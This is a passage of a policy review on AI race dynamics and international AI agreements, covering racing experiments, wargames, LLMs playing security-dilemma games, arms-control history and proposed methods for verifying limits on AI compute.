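The evidence that falling behind encourages carelessness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result is barely significant at the 5 percent level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it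 again.

Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence than tests of registered predictions because researchers choose them after seeing the data, and in a dataset with many variables some comparisons will look impressive by luck. Someone who runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist has a 64 percent chance of at least one passing the 5 percent cut-off. The finding about rivals' moves is the more believable of the two, since it is stronger and people also reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Pham and colleagues recalculated the coefficients from the same players' data and got almost the same numbers, which rules out an arithmetic mistake but not a fluke.

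It is also unclear what caused what, because a rival's last move was partly a response to the player's own earlier moves. An experiment could separate cause from effect by having participants play against a computer that chooses at random.

A larger limitation is that every participant had a rival. Unsafe moves earned more in every round, so some people would probably have chosen them without any competition. Measuring how much of the carelessness racing caused would require a comparison group that plays alone or against a rival known to be careful.

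### Agreements in role-playing games

Unlike the volunteers, players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, can talk, strike deals and check up on each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies.

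Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then simultaneously commit to a few policy actions they devise and to a division of their research effort. They can keep either secret. The facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice. Play continues until someone can build "radically transformative AI", meaning a system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then determines whether the system is safe.

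Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the players had worked on verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. Negotiations that began near the end, under time pressure, mostly failed. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

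Prospects were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. However, players rarely gave priority to auditing the laboratories. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the final system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many players worked in AI or were training to.

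These findings come from the recollections of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they had shared lessons with each other for years, so their accounts are not independent. They describe agreements as rare and defections as common but give no rates.

The rules also produce some of the results. The designers deliberately made companies outpace governments that don't act early. Because the game has to end, a team that cheats on the last turn escapes retaliation, and a team that waits may never get to deploy, whereas real governments expect to deal with each other again. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, so China's conduct in the game reflects what they imagine China would do. The exercise is more useful as a catalogue of ways an agreement can fail than as evidence of how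 often one would.

Experienced policy people disagree about whether to seek an agreement at all. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants advise the US president after intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

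Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. This matches the argument that beliefs about winning determine whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Participants who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage also favoured responses fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures, so a coordination body that meets twice a year would have little to offer them.

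RAND has run 52 two-hour sessions of the exercise across nine scenarios. All the participants sit on the American side, so it cannot show how China would react. Girven, who described the series for RAND, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

### AI models as players

Language models can play hundreds of games cheaply, so researchers can easily change one rule at a time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play a repeated security dilemma. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total.

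| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players who don't know how long the game will last | 81.3% |
| Two players who know it will last ten periods | 100% |

The result for a known end point fits Jervis's point about open-ended games and suggests a reason for the last-minute cheating in Intelligence Rising.

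The models attacked less when they could exchange non-binding messages, but the drop came before they had received any. Players could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and nearly all the attacks, with or without messages, came in the first period. This weakens the result as evidence that summits and hotlines reduce conflict. Either the prospect of talking was enough to make the models more peaceful, or they were reacting to the mention of communication in their instructions.

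The choice of model can matter more than the rules. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same race as the volunteers. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Describing a company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised a model's Unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human players, measured attitude to risk predicted almost nothing about how they played.

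A sensible-looking move also does not prove that a model understands the game. The team tested comprehension in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but they still might not act as governments do. *GPS-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated policymakers can interact plausibly without reproducing what real ones do, and proposes scoring them against recorded decisions.

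### Surveys and forecasts

Opinion research has mostly covered related questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Respondents who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive of these uses, but so, to the researchers' surprise, were those who saw it as risky. Perhaps some people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it. If so, public alarm about AI will not necessarily lead to public pressure for restraint.

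*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to the subject of agreements. It includes a survey question on whether a country should work with others on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. But the question measures a general attitude, and someone can favour cooperation on the climate while opposing limits on their country's AI.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI researchers in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies they would trust. According to the paper, their answers would probably be contradictory for now, but might reveal some unexpected common ground. A forecast of whether an agreement will be reached would be harder to interpret, because it would combine opinions about the technology with guesses about the leaders in office.

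### From online players to governments

The prize for winning the volunteers' race was worth £2. Participants received another £2 for about 20 minutes of their time, plus small earnings from the rounds and the gamble. Their average age was 28, and they played anonymously against someone they would never meet. How often they chose Unsafe is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a company or a ministry would cut corners. It could be too high, because leaders with more to lose from an accident might take more care, or too low, because leaders who fear conquest might take less.

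States also decide differently from individuals. A proposal to skip a safety test passes through officials, lawyers and generals, who may stop a rash decision or push a cautious leader into one. Governments remember past dealings with their rivals and have intelligence about them that is often wrong, whereas the volunteers knew every past move their rival had made and shared no history. The volunteers' setbacks also harmed only themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their carelessness endangers everyone.

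Comparing groups within a game is more useful than measuring how careless players are overall. If two randomly chosen groups play the same race and only one has an inspector, a difference between them shows that inspection can change what people do. Showing that inspection changes what states do would still require historical evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns next, but their experiment included none of them.

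## What the history of arms control shows

Rival states have signed arms control agreements since at least the early nineteenth century. The record of these agreements is probably the best evidence on whether rivals can restrain each other, but it is easy to misread because states choose which treaties to sign.

### What good compliance proves

States keep most of their treaties, although they seldom punish each other for violations. By the early 1990s, several scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly matters and that consultation can settle most violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that the compliance record cannot support this conclusion. They imagine a school district that cuts rehearsals by 75 percent and finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighboring district. The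 orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States may comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

A treaty's depth matters most, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier penalties. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of ending it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

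A treaty with a perfect record may therefore have restrained nobody, while one that states often broke may have restrained them a good deal.

### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare because the inspections needed to prove a state's compliance would also give its rival information that would help it win a war. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in its account because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

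In one model of arms control, monitoring has to be intrusive enough that cheating would probably be caught, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

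Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites that most needed inspection included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the agency that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

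States can avoid this problem if they can check compliance from outside, using spies, satellites or newspapers.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a battleship race among the victors of the First World War. It set the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. It also limited each ship to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, stopped new construction for ten years.

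The treaty included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one through its ordinary sources. Talks on limiting armies and aircraft failed in the same period. Coe and Vaynman explain that those limits would have needed inspectors, because a civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers. But Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

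After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade and competed over cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, so all five signatories built cruisers of about that size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited the total cruiser tonnage of the three largest navies.

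Downs and colleagues report that specialists regard the Washington treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems, as one would expect of a deep treaty. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20 percent larger than announced. Their other main example, the battleship *Yamato*, is weaker evidence because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. Spies could count a rival's ships more easily than they could determine their weight, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. When American officials suspected one, domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

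The ratio that made the treaty possible also helped to end it, because many Japanese naval officers resented being limited to 60 percent of the American fleet. Japan demanded equality and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany. Those changes were probably the larger cause, since a Japan bent on expansion would be very unlikely to have stayed for a better ratio.

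### Missiles

In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the talks failed because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Eight years later, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a freeze on launchers for intercontinental missiles, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, credit a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for spacecraft and warheads. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre. Both changes probably helped, but better satellites are of little use if permitted and forbidden objects look the same.

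SALT I was a shallow agreement. The United States was building no launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had under construction. The race moved to what the agreement didn't limit, such as the number of warheads on each missile. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, would have reduced launchers while allowing the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

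Governments sometimes leave gaps like these on purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability and advantage. The Nixon administration pursued a mixture of them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. A government looking for advantage will try to limit the weapons in which its rival is ahead and leave the others unrestricted.

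The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors access to far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

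Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington typically avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal give this claim some support. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical, but the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under the treaty, which is evidence against this.

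The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and their warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to credit the treaty with all of these cuts, because the Soviet system that would have built more weapons was collapsing. A later treaty, New START (2010), allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which had covers to hide their design.

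CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of the new systems President Putin had announced. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty's only permitted extension ran out in February 2026. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that two-party agreements can avoid the gridlock of larger ones but may break down after geopolitical shocks.

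### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban has to depend on purpose because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty does not provide for routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

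The Biological Weapons Convention changed little in the United States, which had renounced its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated that year, said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. American restraint did not reassure the Soviet side because nobody could verify it.

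In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, which is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe. Governments accepted inspections more readily for chemical weapons, which armies keep in specialised units. But before governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see.

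### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty, but it faced a similar problem. Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer, so each would prefer that others bear the cost of giving up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols. According to Gan's summary, the economist Scott Barrett argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each state.

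The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying out more expensive. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined and, later, products containing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining costs a country 2 units and exclusion costs it 5 units multiplied by the share of the world market inside the treaty. Joining is then cheaper once that share exceeds 40 percent. The protocol took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money for the transition.

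Governments report their production and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Many manufacturers switched to substitutes that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. A 2016 amendment now restricts these substitutes.

Countries have phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, but the treaty may not deserve credit for all of it. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, and cite a study that found polluters were already prepared to make them. That is a good reason to give the treaty less credit for the first few years of cuts, but it explains less of the later phase-out in countries such as China and India, which joined after the trade rules and the promise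 of funding were in place.

### Evidence from larger samples

Four famous cases cannot show how treaties usually perform. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, written by a member of the research team, describes a large review that searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which reported enough detail to pool. The review found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Among treaty design choices, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve results in other areas. This supports Downs and colleagues, although an average across human rights, environmental and security treaties is weak evidence about a particular arms limit between two powers.

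Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by whether observers can tell military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the economy. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Integrated into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements in both | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
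| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in about half | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

They call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The pattern is striking, but the cell contains only five cases, and the same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. They also studied whether and how states reached agreements, not whether those agreements reduced arming.

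### The conditions for success, applied to AI

Five conditions help to explain how the four treaties turned out.

| Condition | Washington treaty | US-Soviet missile treaties | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Five | Two | Open to all | Open to all, but few major producers |
| Countable objects | Large warships | Launchers and missiles | None | Tonnes of listed chemicals |
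| Tolerable checks | Spies and newspapers | Satellites, then limited inspections | No routine checks | Reported data and air samples |
| Benefit from joining | Savings on battleships | Savings and less risk of war | Little beyond a rival's promise | Trade, and aid for poorer countries |
| No fixed inferiority | Japan limited to 60 percent | Roughly equal limits in later treaties | Same ban for all | Extra time for poorer countries |

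These conditions come from the cases they explain, so we should expect them to fit those cases well. AI is a better test, and it only partly meets some of them.

Gan argues that a pause between the two leading AI powers would benefit from having few players and a large shared stake. But private companies do most AI development, and anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it without repeating the research. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get a technology and one defection tempts the others to defect. The two governments could perhaps restrain the most advanced development for a time, but other countries able to catch up would need to join later.

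Inspectors can count chips but not algorithms, and the history of oil pollution suggests that this could make a large difference. Before 1978, governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which port officials could check. As Downs and colleagues recount, ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

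A limit on chips could still fail as SALT I did. Missile designers put more warheads on each permitted launcher, and AI developers could similarly look for algorithms that get more out of each permitted chip. AI moves much faster than shipbuilding did, so negotiators would have less time to close the loophole than the eight years between the Washington and London naval treaties.

Inspections may be the hardest condition to meet. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military systems will look like civilian ones and inspecting either could reveal secrets about much else. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, which makes violations easier to see, but only after the damage is done. A broader ban could also make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised armies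 easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, if they had been willing to give up the economic value. A pause on all frontier AI training would likewise mean inspectors no longer needed to tell military from civilian projects, but both countries would forgo the civilian benefits.

That cost also makes it harder to reward countries for joining. Battleships earned no money, whereas AI promises profits and growth as well as military power. An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol by giving members something that outsiders lack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to non-participants. Those restrictions would put little pressure on a rival that can make its own chips.

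Any limit would also have to be acceptable to the side that is behind. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. A freeze on AI at current levels would invite the same objection from China, and it would be hard to persuade the United States to accept a freeze that let China catch up first.

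Many scholars think states consider arms limits only at rough parity, but in the race models, near-equal rivals were the hardest to restrain. Both could be right. When each superpower had thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones made little difference. Coe and Vaynman note that, for the same reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. But if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a small amount of hidden progress would matter even between equals.

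### Disagreement over the nuclear comparison

Nuclear treaties dominate this debate partly because they provide most of the experience with verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with two major ones in all other arms control since 1945. According to Hatz, Baker thinks that if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare early, they could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to levels that nuclear inspectors have handled.

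*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rejects the comparison. It scores AI against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest case for arms control on all of them. For example, AI brings prestige, whereas nuclear weapons carry a stigma. The paper also argues that uranium enrichment levels separate civilian from military nuclear work, while nothing separates the two in AI. This overstates how easy nuclear control was. Vaynman and Volpe show that the same plants could supply power stations or bombs, and that this worried American officials from the 1950s. Governments accepted nuclear inspectors because those plants stood apart from the rest of the economy and armed forces, so inspectors learned little about either. AI is spreading through both, so inspections could reveal much more. The paper's pessimism about inspections may therefore be justified,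 but for a different reason.

Supporters of the comparison differ in how much they rely on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) regards the nuclear and chemical inspection systems as the strongest precedents for a binding AI regime. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws on nuclear history because of the size of the danger and because AI researchers already know the concepts. Those are good reasons to use nuclear history to explain the problem, but they don't show that the same remedies would work. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on the comparison, defends it for more modest uses, which don't require AI to resemble uranium. It provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which failures to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

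Timing is another difference. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious to every government at once, and between 1944 and 1951 officials seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive. Several works in Hatz's review note that no such consensus exists about AI. But arms control may also become possible without a disaster. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make it possible. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, which fits that argument.

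## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

Rivals have often rejected arms control because inspectors would learn too much. To address this problem for AI, engineers and policy researchers have proposed ways for a verifier to check what a rival's computers are doing without seeing its secrets. Some checks need little more than site visits and cameras, but those that reveal the least still need years of development.

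### What a verifier has to establish

Suppose two governments agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking such a rule into four parts. The verifier has to confirm that:

- the models a developer declares came from the training runs it reported
- those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rule requires
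- the known data centres did nothing else with their chips
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rule

Most verification proposals start with compute. Software and ideas spread easily across borders, but a frontier model needs thousands of chips that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this dependence among the main reasons to verify compute. The supply chain is also narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them.

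Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a government would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which it could hardly do in secret.

### The main methods

| Method | What it can detect | What the rival learns | How it fails | Readiness |
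|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Chips missing from a known site | How many chips there are, and where | Some chips never enter the count | Possible now, if inspectors get access |
| Inspected limits on data links | Training spread across many chips | The site's layout, but no code | Training methods that need little communication | Needs small changes to existing technology |
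| Records that a verifier can recheck | Work that differs from what the developer declared | Possibly code and data, unless a sealed facility does the checking | Forged records and secret channels | Needs years of work |
| Guarantees built into hardware | Forbidden uses of a chip | Very little, if the design works | Tampering and backdoors | Prototype possible within two years, full trust later |
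| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Loyal or frightened staff | Possible now |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Whatever spies find | Gaps, and evidence that outsiders can't check | In use now |

To verify an agreement, inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. For the same reason, inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

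A server could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This method gives only a rough location, and someone who extracts the secret key that identifies the chip can send the reply from another machine.

Limits on data links could make it hard to train a large model across many chips while still letting those chips answer users' questions. Answering questions requires sending out only text, but chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about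 28 hours. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit becomes weaker if developers find ways to train with smaller or less frequent updates.

**Records of training runs.** A data centre can record what its chips do and show that the unaccounted-for time is too short for a violation. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of that size takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it could break the rule in 29 days. If its records account for 95 percent of that time, the remaining 5 percent would take 19 months to add up to a violation. But 20 such data centres could commit one in a month by combining their unrecorded time.

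The verifier also has to check whether the records are true, so it reruns a random sample of the work. If it reruns one task in 1,000 and 1,000 entries are false, it has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 3,000 false entries, the chance is 95 percent. Even after picking a false entry, the verifier will find it difficult to detect the lie if the developer designed the code to pass the rerun.

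Fingerprinting is meant to do this without giving the rival the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have it checked in a sealed facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes combining sealed records with random rechecks in isolated facilities.

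Much of the engineering is unfinished. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) lists open questions about splitting optical signals without weakening them too much and about making enough devices in time. A verifier may also want to wipe a machine's memory so that no undeclared work remains there. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey) reports that a wipe takes about 24 hours on one current Nvidia system, mostly because its disks are slow, and estimates 43 minutes without the disks. A day-long wipe would be too slow for a data centre to run very often.

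A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or stop the chip from connecting to other chips without permission. If someone opens the case, the flexHEG could destroy the chip.

Getting two rivals to trust the same device is the harder problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. China would worry that an American security chip had been weakened in a similar way. One solution is for each bloc to build its own processor to the same specification and for the device to lock if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the case around the two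 processors, perhaps by putting one bloc's case inside the other's. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in 1,000, which gives a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them.

An engineer who knows about a secret project can report it without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues say this is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for caution, since Moscow denied it for years despite its huge workforce.

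### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. One consists of security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, taps on network cables and sensors that measure signals such as power use, to estimate how much work the chips have done. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, but if all six were used together, a cheater would have to evade every one.

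This redundancy helps more when the layers fail independently. If three layers each missed 30 percent of violations and their failures were unrelated, less than 3 percent of violations would get past all three. But a government that can keep its engineers quiet in interviews can probably keep them away from a whistleblower line too. Combining different kinds of methods, such as cable taps and interviews, should therefore help more than adding another of the same kind.

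The technical layers still need a lot of work. For the chips, someone has to develop open security designs, persuade leading manufacturers to adopt them and find a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. For the taps, researchers have to show that recorded traffic can prove a cluster ran only the declared work. For the sensors, they need good predictions of how much power a task should use and tests that catch fake training data. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical layers until that work makes substantial progress. The three personnel layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

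Estimates of the time needed are rough. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten put the monitoring technology for one proposed agreement at one to two years away. The two estimates are for different devices, but the later one suggests that the wait has shortened little. According to a secondhand account in *Fides*, an open-source test program, the hardware firm Amodo Design rated only four of 17 engineering tasks as active, and most of the rest as not started or not on track.

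### How a breach of Plan A would come to light

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026 as part of the scenario "AI 2040", proposes a detailed agreement between the United States and China. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step, and pause from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts. They register every chip factory and large buyer and move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Developers publish the size of their training runs and prove that they are running the code they claim to be.

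How a breach would come to light depends on where it happens. If a factory secretly sold chips, auditors from the rival country would find that its output didn't match deliveries to licensed sites. If a company secretly trained a model inside a licensed site, it would have to disguise the run as permitted work or leave chip-hours unexplained. A random recheck might then fail to reproduce the declared result.

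Chips that a government hid before the deal are much harder to find, because they are never counted. Investigators would have to trace them through manufacturers' sales records, or rely on spies and informants. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimated in an interview that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). AI Futures Project estimates that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent confidence range, so there is a 10 percent chance that China could hide more than 1.4 percent, if the remaining probability is split evenly.

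Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to Plan A, describes the result as at least 98.5 percent of China's chips being in audited sites. That is a stronger claim than the project's estimate, which is a share of the world's compute. If China owned 15 percent of the world's compute, for example, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's compute would mean hiding about 9 percent of its own.

The plan tolerates some hidden chips on the assumption that a covert project would be slow. AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the compute, AI-driven research would speed up about six times more slowly (80 percent range: 3.5 to 8). Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the group's calculations, a covert project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

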